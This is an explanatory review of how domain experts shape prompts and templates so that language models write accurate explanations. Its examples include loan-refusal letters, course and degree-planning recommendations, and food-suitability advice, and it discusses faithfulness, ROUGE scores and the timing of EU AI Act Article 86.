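# Human-in-the-loop prompt engineering for textual explanations from language models

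## What is an expert-designed explanation, and what would make it accurate?

An expert-designed explanation is a text that a language model writes, under the direction of someone who knows the field, to account for a recommendation, prediction or decision. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It starts from a text called the prompt, and prompt engineering means writing prompts that produce the output one wants. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person takes part at some stage. For explanations, that person is usually a domain expert, such as a credit officer, teacher or physician.

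A refused loan shows how the parts fit together. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, on records of loan applications from 1970s Germany. It gave one applicant a 70% probability of being a bad credit risk, far above the 25% at which the researchers counted credit as denied. They then had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a letter to the applicant. According to the letter, the main obstacle was the loan's length of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. The letter then lists a checking account holding between 0 and 200 marks, and says that the applicant's credit history counted in their favor.

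The prompt supplied all of the language model's information about this applicant. It stated the goal, described the dataset and explained SHAP values, which are numbers for how far each fact about the applicant pushed the prediction up or down. It then listed the applicant's details beside the averages for accepted applicants, along with the predicted probability, the threshold and the three largest SHAP values. It ended with the writing task and limits on content and style. The source data are the facts that the finished text has to match. This text is a narrative, meaning prose that a language model writes from the output of a technical explanation method.

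Claude chose its own sentences in that letter. A lender that wanted more control could ask a credit officer to write a template, a fixed outline of the explanation with gaps for each case:

> We refused your application mainly because of MAIN FACTOR. You asked for VALUE; approved applicants average VALUE. ADVICE.

Each gap is a slot. Ordinary code can copy the two values from the source data, while the language model, or the officer, writes the advice. (Researchers often call a reusable prompt a template too, but the prompt and the outline of the explanation are separate documents.)

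### Why institutions want such texts

A lender could send the applicant the SHAP values, but few applicants would know how to interpret a figure like +0.135. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues on behalf of European consumer groups that people have little to contest in decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing without reasons they can understand. A credit officer could write a good letter by hand, but not thousands a week.

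Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can demand an explanation from an organization that used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision about them. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Article 86 contains no explicit test of whether an explanation is accurate.

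Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, but it has no practical force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, those rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. In *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides on the proposed amendment, European Commission officials explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody is subject to Article 86 before then. The adopted regulation has the same structure, so the same reasoning should hold. A refused applicant can therefore expect to rely on the article from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

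Some applicants may wait longer, because under the amended Article 111 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), the Act covers systems already in service before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a private bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged would owe no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

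### Explanations before language models

Programs explained their conclusions decades before language models existed. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, reasoned with if-then rules and could show which rules had led it to a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues used MYCIN as their main example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. They held that experts, and laypeople seeking advice, are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

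The usual technique was to translate the program's code, or a record of the steps it had run, into English. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout pointed out that such a translation can tell a user what the program did but not why that was reasonable, because the programmer uses that knowledge to write the code but doesn't record it there. Suppose a program refuses any loan over 36 months to an applicant with less than 200 marks in the bank. Translating the rule would tell the applicant that the limit is 36 months, but not why. To supply the reason, programmers resorted to canned text, which they wrote in advance and stored in the program, sometimes with gaps for the values of the case.

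With canned text, the program printed only sentences that a person had already written, with values copied from its own records. But the text could stop matching the rule it explained. If a programmer raised the limit to 48 months and forgot to edit the stored text, the program kept printing the old reason.

The same arrangement made these explanations stiff. Every applicant who fell under a rule received the same sentence, and someone refused on three grounds received three sentences in a row. A reader who didn't understand the text could only read it again, because the program couldn't rephrase it. A language model can join the grounds into a paragraph, rephrase them and answer questions about them, but nobody has read its sentences in advance.

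### Where an expert can act

An expert can try to win back some of that control before the model writes, while it writes or after it has finished.

Most of the work before generation goes into the prompt and the template. The expert decides what every explanation must contain, writes instructions and perhaps supplies a sample explanation for the model to imitate (papers call this an exemplar or a few-shot example). Small choices matter, such as which group an applicant is compared with. Van den Bulck and his co-authors compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, because they judged this more relevant to someone just refused than the whole-dataset averages used in earlier studies. A credit officer might make the same choice from experience. Doing this work once for all later letters saves time, but the expert has not seen the cases to which it will apply. For example, an instruction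 to discuss the applicant's income may lead the model to invent a figure when the file contains none.

During generation, the expert works on a single case. The officer might read the file and write the advice slot, leaving the rest to code and the model, or might answer an applicant's follow-up question that can't be answered from the source data. This adds knowledge that is not in any prompt, but it takes an expert's time for every letter.

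The reviewer reads each letter after it is generated and approves, corrects or rejects it before it goes out. No one else in the process sees the finished text before the applicant does. To catch an error, the reviewer has to compare the text with the source data, but a fluent letter gives little reason to do so. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it is called automation bias. A reviewer who keeps correcting the same mistake can also add a line to the instructions to help prevent it in later letters.

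### What the text has to match

SHAP values are the most common source data for narratives about predictions. The method starts from a base value, the model's average prediction before it takes account of anything about the case. It then gives each feature (each fact that the model takes in) a share of the difference between the base value and the actual prediction. Here is an invented version of the loan case with only three features:

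| Step | Contribution | Predicted risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.45 |
| Loan length, 48 months | +0.20 | 0.65 |
| Checking account, 0–200 marks | +0.10 | 0.75 |
| Credit history | −0.05 | 0.70 |

The contributions always add up in this way. Working out each one is harder, because the effect of a feature can depend on which others the model already has. Suppose the loan length raises the predicted risk by 0.18 if it comes in before the account balance, and by 0.22 if it comes in after, since a long loan is worse news from someone with little in the bank. Three features can come in six different orders, and the length precedes the balance in half of them. Its SHAP value is the average over all six, 0.20. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula:

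$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*. The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when *i* joins the group, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

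A real narrative usually covers only some of the SHAP values in the sum. The classifier in the German loan case used 17 features and the prompt gave SHAP values for three, so the factors in the letter do not add up to the 70%. A SHAP value of +0.20 also gives the size and direction of an effect but does not explain why a long loan should be risky. If a narrative offers such a reason, it came from the language model or the expert.

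Explanations of recommendations often draw on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail. In the triple (*The Godfather*, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola), the film is the head and the director is the tail. The triple (*The Conversation*, directed by, Francis Ford Coppola) has the same tail, so a program can follow the link from a film a viewer liked to one they have not seen. With both triples in its prompt, a language model can write, "You liked *The Godfather*, and *The Conversation* has the same director."

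### Four meanings of "accurate"

An explanation is factually correct if its statements about the world are true, and faithful to the source data if they match the facts given in the prompt. Usually the two go together, but suppose the film graph dates *The Conversation* to 1947, a slip for 1974. The sentence "*The Conversation* came out in 1947" is then faithful to the source data but false. A language model that learned the right year in training might write 1974 instead, which is true but unfaithful. There is a case for preferring the faithful sentence, because anyone with the source data can check it, and correcting the graph once corrects every text generated from it afterward. A model that silently departs from its data will also sometimes do so when the data is right.

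When that happens, the explanation often contains a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the source data. "Your credit history counted against you" would sound plausible in a refusal letter, but for the German applicant the opposite was true. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models made such statements in loan narratives. For narratives built on SHAP values, a checker can count these errors by type. Value accuracy is the share of features whose value the text gives correctly, and sign and rank accuracy measure the same for direction of influence and order of importance.

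Faithfulness to the model's decision process is a stricter standard. The sentence about Coppola is true and matches the graph, but if the recommender picked *The Conversation* because many people watched it that week, the sentence gives the wrong reason. Matching the source data is enough only if that data captures how the model made the decision. In the loan case, the SHAP values may misrepresent the classifier, and the letter may misrepresent the SHAP values. A self-explanation, in which a language model explains its own answer, has no table of values in between. Even if the text matches every fact in the prompt, those facts may not have produced the answer.

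Expert alignment is the degree to which an explanation relies on the criteria a domain expert would use. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this property, gives the example of two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One model's explanation cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not put first. The other's cites a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate, and is much better aligned. But if the patient's chart contained no temperature reading, the second explanation would be unfaithful to the source data, even if it sounded medically sensible.

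Alignment can also conflict with faithfulness to the decision process, which is important for any method that lets experts control the text. Suppose the first model did rely on age and visible distress. Its explanation is then faithful but badly aligned, and a clinician ought to see it because it shows that the model is right for poor reasons. If an expert instructs the model to write about temperature and heart rate instead, other experts will prefer the text, but the fault in the model will be harder to find.

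An explanation can have all four properties and still not help the person who reads it. For example, "Loan length contributed +0.20 to your predicted risk" could pass every test above without helping the applicant understand what to change before applying again.

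## How does a language model fill in an expert's template?

In *Knowledge Graphs as Context Sources for LLM-Based Explanations of Learning Recommendations*, Rasheed, Weber and Fathi (2024) of the University of Siegen in Germany had OpenAI's GPT-4 fill in templates that explain recommended courses. Their recommender picks a path of courses toward a learner's goal. The explanation has to cover why each course is on the path and how it helps the learner reach that goal.

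The source data come from a knowledge graph of teaching materials with four levels: learning goals, courses, topics and open educational resources. Every item has a title, a description and other metadata. Because different experts wrote the items over time, a text-mining program compares their topics and adds a link between any two that are similar enough. For each recommended course, the system then retrieves four kinds of information:

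- the course's place in the hierarchy, between a learning goal and its own topics
- links to items with similar content
- the community around the course, meaning a group of closely connected items that people often need together in some field of work
- descriptions and other metadata of the connected items

*Supporting Student Decisions on Learning Recommendations* (Abu-Rasheed, Abdulsalam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why the community matters. A computer scientist's course on data analysis would have links to data visualization and database management, while a health expert's course with the same name would have links to patient data privacy and digital health records. The course title alone would not be enough for GPT-4 to identify which course it had to explain.

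None of this information shows how the recommender chose the course. The algorithm weighs possible paths through the graph, but the prompt doesn't include the weights. An explanation can therefore match the graph perfectly without showing a learner why the algorithm chose this course over another suitable one.

### The prompt and the template

The prompt has a task part and a context part. The task part states the learner's question as a set of tasks, which the researchers expected to keep GPT-4 close to what the learner wanted to know. The context part gives GPT-4 a role, such as a teacher, and defines terms that mean something different in the field than in everyday speech. It also includes the information from the graph, labeled as supporting content.

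Experts influence the role and the definitions, and they helped design the template, which determines what every explanation contains. Code retrieves the supporting content for each course.

Here is an invented template for the health version of the data analysis course:

> We recommend COURSE as a step toward GOAL. It covers TOPICS. It goes well with RELATED COURSE because CONNECTION. Before you start, ask yourself: REFLECTION

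| Slot | Text for a nurse | Source | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COURSE, GOAL, RELATED COURSE | Data Analysis; Digital Care; Patient Data Privacy | Titles in the graph | Code |
| TOPICS | how to clean and summarize a table of measurements | Course description | Language model |
| CONNECTION | the measurements you will analyze belong to real patients | Community and linked descriptions | Language model |
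| REFLECTION | Which figures on your ward do you rely on without knowing how anyone calculated them? | Knowledge of the nurse's work | Expert |

The Siegen design allows this kind of division because experts can fill slots directly. In the test, however, GPT-4 filled all of them. Rasheed and colleagues wanted to compare GPT-4's output with reference texts drawn from the experts' input, and a slot filled by an expert would have made the comparison less clear.

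### What the word-overlap scores measured

The researchers collected 52 human-written texts that explained the content of 10 recommended learning paths. For each text, GPT-4 wrote one explanation with the graph context and one without it, at about the same length. The researchers scored each explanation against the human text with ROUGE, a set of measures that Lin (2004) introduced for judging automatic summaries. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written one.

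The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives formulas that amount to the following:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in generated text}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in human text}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is precision, *R* is recall, and *F*₁ combines them. ROUGE-2 computes the same scores for pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

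Precision and recall were clearly higher with graph context, according to Rasheed and colleagues, who published the scores as a bar chart without printing the numbers. But a high score doesn't mean that a text is right. Suppose an expert wrote:

> Take statistics before machine learning because the second course builds on the first.

and the language model wrote:

> Take machine learning before statistics because the second course builds on the first.

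The model's advice is backward, but it uses exactly the same 13 words, so it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. A third sentence, "You need statistics first, since machine learning relies on it," gives the right advice in different words. The *F*₁ scores against the expert's sentence are:

| Generated sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed advice | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Correct advice, reworded | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

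Length can also distort the score. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is just "1813". A correct 12-word sentence that also names Jane Austen shares only that one word with the reference, so its *F*₁ is 0.15. The Siegen researchers avoided this problem by fixing the length. Measures that compare meanings instead of exact words don't reliably catch reversed statements, either. In a preliminary analysis for *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, such measures gave scores above 0.85 to plausible statements that reversed the facts.

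Another reason for caution about the Siegen scores is that the reference texts came from descriptions and reflection notes in the course metadata, and the graph context supplied GPT-4 with metadata from the same collection. A model that reuses words from its prompt will probably match such references better, whether or not its explanation is better. The scores are good evidence that GPT-4 used the material it received, but weaker evidence that learners got a better text.

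ROUGE also needs a human-written text for every case. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Course Recommendation Systems with Explainable AI*, therefore considered it a poor fit for course recommendations and asked instructors to rate the explanations instead.

### Zero errors in 52 explanations

Rasheed and colleagues also checked, with a domain expert's help, whether the explanations were true. They found none that was wrong or misleading, with or without graph context.

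GPT-4 could still make a fair number of errors even though none were found in these 52 explanations. Suppose each explanation has the same probability *p* of containing an error, independently of the others. The probability of finding no errors in 52 is then (1 − *p*)⁵², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.6%, or one explanation in 18. This is the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate.

The real bound is higher, because the 52 texts came from only 10 learning paths. Explanations of the same path draw on overlapping parts of the graph, so a mistake there could affect several of them. In the extreme case, where all explanations of a path are right or wrong together, the study would contain only 10 independent observations and the upper bound would be 26%. To lower the bound to 1%, the researchers would have needed 299 independent explanations without an error.

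GPT-4 made no detected errors with or without the graph, so the study could not measure any gain in correctness. The researchers inferred that the difference in scores came from relevance, because if two texts are equally long and neither is wrong, the one that shares less with the reference must contain more irrelevant text. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a text can also score low by using different words from the reference. But the people who read the explanations also found less irrelevant text in those with graph context.

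These readers were eight learners and five domain experts. They rated the quality of the explanations with graph context at 4.7 out of 5, but the researchers don't give a matching rating for those without it. All 13 had a doctorate or were graduate students, so they were probably more comfortable with dense text than many learners would be. Rasheed and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want a larger test and a comparison with other language models.

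### What the experts found missing

The evaluation deliberately excluded phrasing, on the grounds that no single style is correct. Three of the five experts objected that phrasing affects an explanation's meaning and that choosing the right words is not enough. The reversed advice about statistics supports their objection, because its only error is the order of the words.

Four experts wanted explanations that help learners reflect on how the material could affect their own situation, such as their daily work. Rasheed and colleagues concluded that this required a human mentor and that the language model could not do it. However, they had kept learners' personal data out of the prompts to comply with EU data protection law, because GPT-4 ran on another company's servers. Without information about someone's work, a human writer could not have related the course to it either. The study therefore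 doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have written these explanations if it had been given the data.

Abu-Rasheed and colleagues next built a chatbot that lets learners reach a human mentor. It is limited to six kinds of question, such as the reason for a recommendation or the benefit of a course. A classifier sorts each question into one of these kinds or into "other". If the chatbot can't place a question, it asks the learner to rephrase it, and after three attempts it suggests a mentor. Learners can also request a mentor at any time. The learner and mentor then talk directly, and either can ask the chatbot for an answer.

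Experts had more influence on this prompt. The researchers surveyed educators and turned their answers into rules about response length, what information to include or leave out, and what technical terms mean. The rules were meant to prevent responses that a teacher would not accept or use with students.

The classifier sorted 88% of 182 test questions correctly. It was less reliable at identifying requests for the reason behind a recommendation, the most important kind of question for an explanation system. Only half of the questions it labeled this way were such requests. Some of the mislabeled questions asked about the benefit of a course but were worded like requests for justification.

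Nine participants rated the quality of the chatbot's answers at 4.4 out of 5, with one of the researchers playing the mentor. They gave lower ratings in the two scenarios where the chatbot was supposed to redirect them instead of answering. Because the researchers recommended the same path to everyone, they left out the question of how a course relates to the learner's daily work, which the experts in the earlier study had found missing.

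The complaint came up again when one expert called a response "not wrong" but would not give it to students "because it doesn't enable them to reflect". Abu-Rasheed and colleagues suggest that systems should place several partial outputs in the slots of a larger template, rather than display a model's output whole. This would give educators more control. It would also let a mentor write the reflection slot while the model fills the others.

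The approach later became part of a complete recommender. *Integrating Learning Context and Explainability in Educational Recommender Systems* (Abu-Rasheed, 2025) tested this recommender with nursing staff in two homes for the elderly. The thesis reports better learner satisfaction and outcomes, but since the staff used the whole system, we can't tell from this result how much the explanations contributed.

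### Leaving the reasons to a solver

In the Siegen system, GPT-4 receives relevant material but still has to work out which parts are reasons. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) give that task to a constraint solver, a program that looks for a solution satisfying a list of exact rules. One of their two applications plans a degree by spreading subjects over six semesters so that the student gains the skills for a chosen job.

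Suppose the plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4. The system handles the question in these steps:

1. It turns the question into an extra rule: Programming Fundamentals must be in semester 4.
2. It adds this to the university's rules, and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original.
3. If no such plan exists, the solver returns a set of rules that contradict one another. The set is minimal, in the sense that removing any one rule would end the contradiction.
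4. Code expresses each rule in English, using a template sentence that an expert wrote for that type of rule.
5. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the sentences into an explanation.

In this case the solver returns the student's request and eight of the university's rules. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn and requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. Both of those require Programming Fundamentals. A student who waited until semester 4 to take Programming Fundamentals could take one of them in semester 5 at the earliest. That would leave only semester 6, a spring semester, for Operating Systems Programming.

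This system uses the expert's template differently from the Siegen system. Code fills the two slots in a template such as "Subject h must be planned before Subject j", and the filled sentence goes into GPT-4o's prompt along with the question, the plan and a list of which rules are connected. The student never sees the filled sentence. Each new field needs an expert only to write these templates and to define how the system translates questions into rules.

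The researchers tested whether the list of connections helped. In the degree-planning test, GPT-4o's explanations mentioned 84% of the solver's reasons on average with the list, and 64% without it. For a second application, project scheduling, the figures were 85% and 69%. Both versions of the prompt contained all the reasons, so GPT-4o left some out even when it only had to put them into words. When there were fewer than five reasons, it could give complete explanations without the list.

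This score needs some care, because an omission is not always a loss. The account above of why semester 4 is too late doesn't mention that Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming run only in spring, although both rules are in the solver's set. The argument works without them, but the score would count them as missing. (The solver needed them because its mathematical versions of the other rules covered only some of the semesters.)

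The score can also miss a mistake. GPT-4o's explanation for this student covers all eight reasons, and Lera-Leri and colleagues describe it as free of errors. But after naming Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming, it continues, "These subjects, in turn, need to be completed" before Operating Systems Programming. That reads as if the student had to take both, when the rule requires only one. Object Oriented Programming isn't in the student's plan. The solver and the expert's sentence both had the rule right, but GPT-4o's final wording changed the meaning.

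The solver's advantage is clearest when a student asks for a reason and there isn't one. For example, moving Programming Fundamentals to semester 3 would break no rule and produce an equally good plan. When a student asks why the subject isn't there, the solver finds no contradiction, so the system can answer that semester 3 would be just as good. The researchers also asked a language model the same question, giving it the plan and the data but no solver. The question implied that there was a reason, and the model gave a false one, that the change would violate the timing of prerequisites.

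An earlier system, *TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), suggests how often a model goes wrong without a solver. It too used a solver to find the reasons for a course schedule and a language model, GPT-4.1, to word them. Vasileiou and Yeoh compared it with GPT-4.1 alone, given the schedule, all the rules and some sample explanations. On 550 questions, they judged all of the combined system's explanations correct, compared with 54.1% of those from GPT-4.1 alone. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 alone fell from 62% for questions about one course to 46.5% for questions about six.

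Zero errors in 550 gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the error rate, using the same calculation as for the Siegen study and again assuming independence. But Vasileiou and Yeoh graded the explanations themselves. They also expected newer models with better reasoning to narrow the gap, and language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, so 54.1% is probably far too low for a current one. The solver still has the advantage that anyone can check its reasons against the rules.

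Neither study tested whether students find the explanations useful, though Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to. Their degree-planning explanations scored 20.8 on the Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of education a reader needs, and a bachelor's student has usually had fewer than 17.

### How much freedom the model has

These systems differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model. Three invented versions of a sentence about the data analysis course show the range:

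| What the model receives | Resulting sentence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; code copies the titles into a fixed sentence | "Data Analysis comes before Digital Health Records." | The graph is wrong, or the code copies the wrong entry |
| The order of the courses and their descriptions | "Data Analysis comes first, because it teaches you to summarize the measurements that health records contain." | The model also changes a fact or adds a reason |
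| Only the title of the course | "You did well in statistics, so Data Analysis is a natural next step." | The model also invents the facts |

Using code to copy names, numbers and dates into the template is the safest choice, because the model can't introduce errors into them. The drawback is that the text is stiff, like the old canned text.

A model that writes from supplied facts can connect them and adapt the wording, but it often adds connections that were not supplied. Li and colleagues reproduce an explanation that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote from a student's grades and the course descriptions. The model wrote that passing several engineering courses "implies a capacity for independent research". The courses may well be in the student's record, but passing them doesn't establish that capacity. Checking names and grades would not catch this kind of addition, because they could all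 be right. Measures of value, sign and rank accuracy have a similar limit when applied to narratives about predictions.

A model writing free text has to find the facts as well as the words. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* by having the model gpt-oss-120b explain movie recommendations using 18 prompts that varied in content. Some included the user's viewing history or the path through a knowledge graph that led to the movie. Others gave only the movie's title, sometimes with a note about the user's expertise or the purpose of the explanation.

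When the prompt had no information about the user's tastes, the model invented a viewing history or a favorite genre. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger and a smaller model. The prompts probably encouraged this, because they told the model to write an explanation for the user, be as detailed as possible and output nothing else. A model that followed those instructions had no way to report that it lacked the necessary facts. Study participants still rated such explanations above ones based on the recommender's actual path.

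Adding more data to the prompt did not always help, because the model didn't necessarily use it in the explanation. When a prompt contained both the viewing history and the recommender's path, the explanation followed the path and ignored the rest of the history. Wardatzky and colleagues suspect that the prompt had become too long and dense, and advise keeping the information in it to a minimum.

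One remedy is to let the model decline to answer. In *Aurora*, a system for academic advising, Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) use a template with fields for who, what, when, where, why and how. A program checks prerequisites and credit limits, then fills the fields with facts from a course database. The language model may only put these facts into words, and it must output a fixed code for insufficient context if something it needs is missing. On a test set of 20 questions, the system consistently gave the right fallback response to those it could not answer.

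This still relies on the model to detect the gap and follow the instruction. Ordinary code could check many of the slots instead. If the graph has no related course for Data Analysis, a program can remove the sentence about related courses before the template goes to the model. That wouldn't work for the reflection slot, because the missing information is about the learner and isn't in the graph. A program can detect that the slot is empty, but someone who knows the learner has to fill it.

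## How do experts turn what they know into instructions?

Educators shaped the Siegen chatbot's prompt by answering a survey. That works only if experts can predict what a model will get wrong. Another method is to show experts the model's explanations and ask what they would change. Szymanski, Wimer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Integrating Expertise in LLMs* with 12 registered dietitians who had 1 to 30 years of experience. The researchers wanted GPT-4 to tell shoppers whether a packaged food suits their diet, and why.

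They chose five products: a breakfast cereal, cottage cheese, frozen burgers, canned soup and fruit cups. They wrote three prompts for each one. Level 1 contained only the product's name and size. Level 2 added the Nutrition Facts label and the ingredients. Level 3 also described an imaginary shopper who was lactose intolerant and had goals such as losing weight and eating more fiber. In every prompt, they asked about the same five topics: health benefits, allergens, dietary restrictions, shelf life compared with cost, and healthier substitutes.

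Each dietitian read all 15 explanations, taking two to three minutes over each, with the label and ingredients at hand for checking. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four measures. These are the mean ratings:

| Measure | Level 1: name only | Level 2: plus label | Level 3: plus goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.35 |
| Conciseness | 3.92 | 4.30 | 4.32 |
| Quality | 3.73 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
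| Accuracy | 3.77 | 4.23 | 4.40 |

The label improved every rating. The accuracy gain was 0.46 points, a little over twice its standard error if all the ratings are independent. Adding the shopper's goals raised accuracy by only another 0.17 points, about one standard error, while coherence and quality fell slightly.

Part of the gain may come from the procedure. Every dietitian saw the three levels in the same order and knew which one they were reading, so they may have expected the later explanations to be better. Each accuracy rating is also an impression of the whole text, so we can't infer from a mean of 4.40 what share of the statements were true.

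### What the dietitians objected to

The dietitians' comments were more useful than their ratings, because the researchers could turn a comment into an instruction.

Some errors came from missing data. When GPT-4 had only the name of the cottage cheese, it warned that the product might not suit certain gluten-free diets. Once it had the ingredients, it correctly described the cheese as gluten-free.

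Other errors remained even with the label. GPT-4 wrote that the burgers did not fit a low-sodium diet, but a serving contains 85 mg of sodium, and a food counts as low in sodium up to 140 mg. The label gave the amount but not the cutoff, so GPT-4 needed a rule for interpreting the number rather than more facts about the burgers. Dietitians know that rule so well that they might not think to mention it until they see someone get it wrong.

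They also found that GPT-4:

- named lactose as the allergen in cottage cheese, although lactose is a sugar and people with a milk allergy react to the protein
- recommended soy- and almond-based cottage cheeses, which the dietitians said were not on the market
- implied that gluten-free and organic products are healthier for everyone
- credited the soup with "a healthy dose" of fiber and potassium without giving a reason

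Several objections were about omissions. One dietitian said that nobody eats cereal without some form of milk, so an explanation for a lactose-intolerant shopper should cover the milk too. Another noted that the percentages on the label assume a diet of 2,000 calories a day, which is too many for some people. Others worried that shoppers would have trouble with words like "detracting".

The published explanations contain at least one error that the paper doesn't discuss. GPT-4 wrote that the soup was unsuitable for vegans because of its hydrolyzed soy protein, but soy is a plant. So the dietitians' list is probably incomplete, which is unsurprising given how little time they had for each text. The explanations date from August 2023, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even a much better model would need to be given any cutoff that exists only in one clinic's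 or lender's internal rules.

### From objections to a template

The researchers condensed the comments into eight guidelines. These include supplying the label and official dietary guidelines, giving example sentences, defining "low" and "high", banning vague phrases such as "healthy dose", and writing at a fifth-grade reading level. They used the guidelines to write a template, which they stored in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and reference files.

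Six of the 12 dietitians then revised the template in two focus groups, one of four people and one of two. The researchers showed an explanation on a shared screen, and the group discussed it until they agreed on a change. The researchers edited the instructions and generated the explanation again, and the group continued until it was satisfied. Some of the changes were:

| Part of the template | First version | After the focus groups |
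|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | "This product is a RATING for your diet because REASON", where RATING is a good, ok or bad choice | "Product Rating: RATING for your diet because REASON", where RATING is suitable or unsuitable |
| Sodium | Low below 5% of the Daily Value, high from 20% | Also: low up to 140 mg, high above 300 mg |
| Allergens | List any known allergens | List them only if they matter for the user's goals |
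| Substitutes | Suggest products from known brands | Suggest two or three, and include a store brand |

The new sodium rule gives GPT-4 the cutoff it lacked for the burgers. The dietitians asked for brand names in the example sentences to stop GPT-4 from inventing substitutes. The researchers found that an example worked better than a description for showing GPT-4 how to write the reason in the opening sentence.

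Making changes one at a time also left contradictions in the template. It still has the old percentages beside the new sodium cutoffs. A serving of the cottage cheese has 350 mg of sodium, or 15% of the Daily Value, so it is high by the new rule but not by the old one. The template also has an instruction for GPT-4 to give nutrient amounts and, further down, another to leave them out.

In the published example, GPT-4 gave the amounts when explaining the soup, but it also listed wheat and soy as allergens, although the shopper's stated problem was lactose. After adding an instruction, someone therefore has to check whether the model follows it.

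### Did the revised template work?

Szymanski and colleagues report that the dietitians found the new explanations clearer and more consistent, and that example sentences reduced errors. However, they did not count the errors or collect ratings for the revised template, so there are no numbers to compare with the first study's.

The paper shows an old and a new explanation of the soup side by side, but the old one is from Level 1, when GPT-4 had only the product's name. Level 3 would be a fairer comparison because it included the label and the shopper's goals. The Level 3 explanation says the soup has 4 g of fiber per serving, and the new one says 3 g. Unless the label changed between August and November 2023, at least one of these figures is wrong.

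The study can't show whether the revised template is better than the first one, or which change helped. The dietitians who judged the new explanations had asked for the changes and had already seen two of the three products. The format, the instructions and the reference files all changed at once, and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 in the meantime.

A test of this would run both templates on new products with the same model and source data. Dietitians who took no part in the revision would count the errors without knowing which template produced each text. The test would also need shoppers, since the study has no evidence on whether they understand the explanations or choose better food.

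### Making the process repeatable

The first focus group asked for the product's "good" and "bad" aspects under separate headings. The second found those words vague and changed them to "Health Benefits" and "Considerations". A third group might have changed them again, so the final wording depends partly on who took part.

Shah (2023), in *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science With Human in the Loop*, proposes a way to reduce this dependence. Shah wrote the procedure for researchers who use language models to label data, but it applies equally well to explanations. The concern is that someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until the output looks right may be fitting it to their own taste and to a few examples. The procedure has four phases:

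1. Write a simple first prompt and generate some responses.
2. Settle the criteria for a good response. At least two people apply draft criteria to the same responses independently, then measure how often they agree. If agreement is too low, they discuss the differences, revise the criteria and try again on new responses.
3. Improve the prompt in the same way, using the finished criteria to judge the responses.
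4. Optionally, have new people judge a random sample of responses to unseen data.

The criteria come before the prompt because people need to know what they are looking for before they can tell whether a change to the prompt helped. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians, math teachers, ordinary users and language models to write criteria, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three responses. The experts' criteria drew on knowledge that wasn't in the prompt, which is another reason to start early. For example, one dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the Daily Value for added sugars. A language model's criterion required only a detailed assessment of added sugars, so a response could meet it and still get the cutoff wrong.

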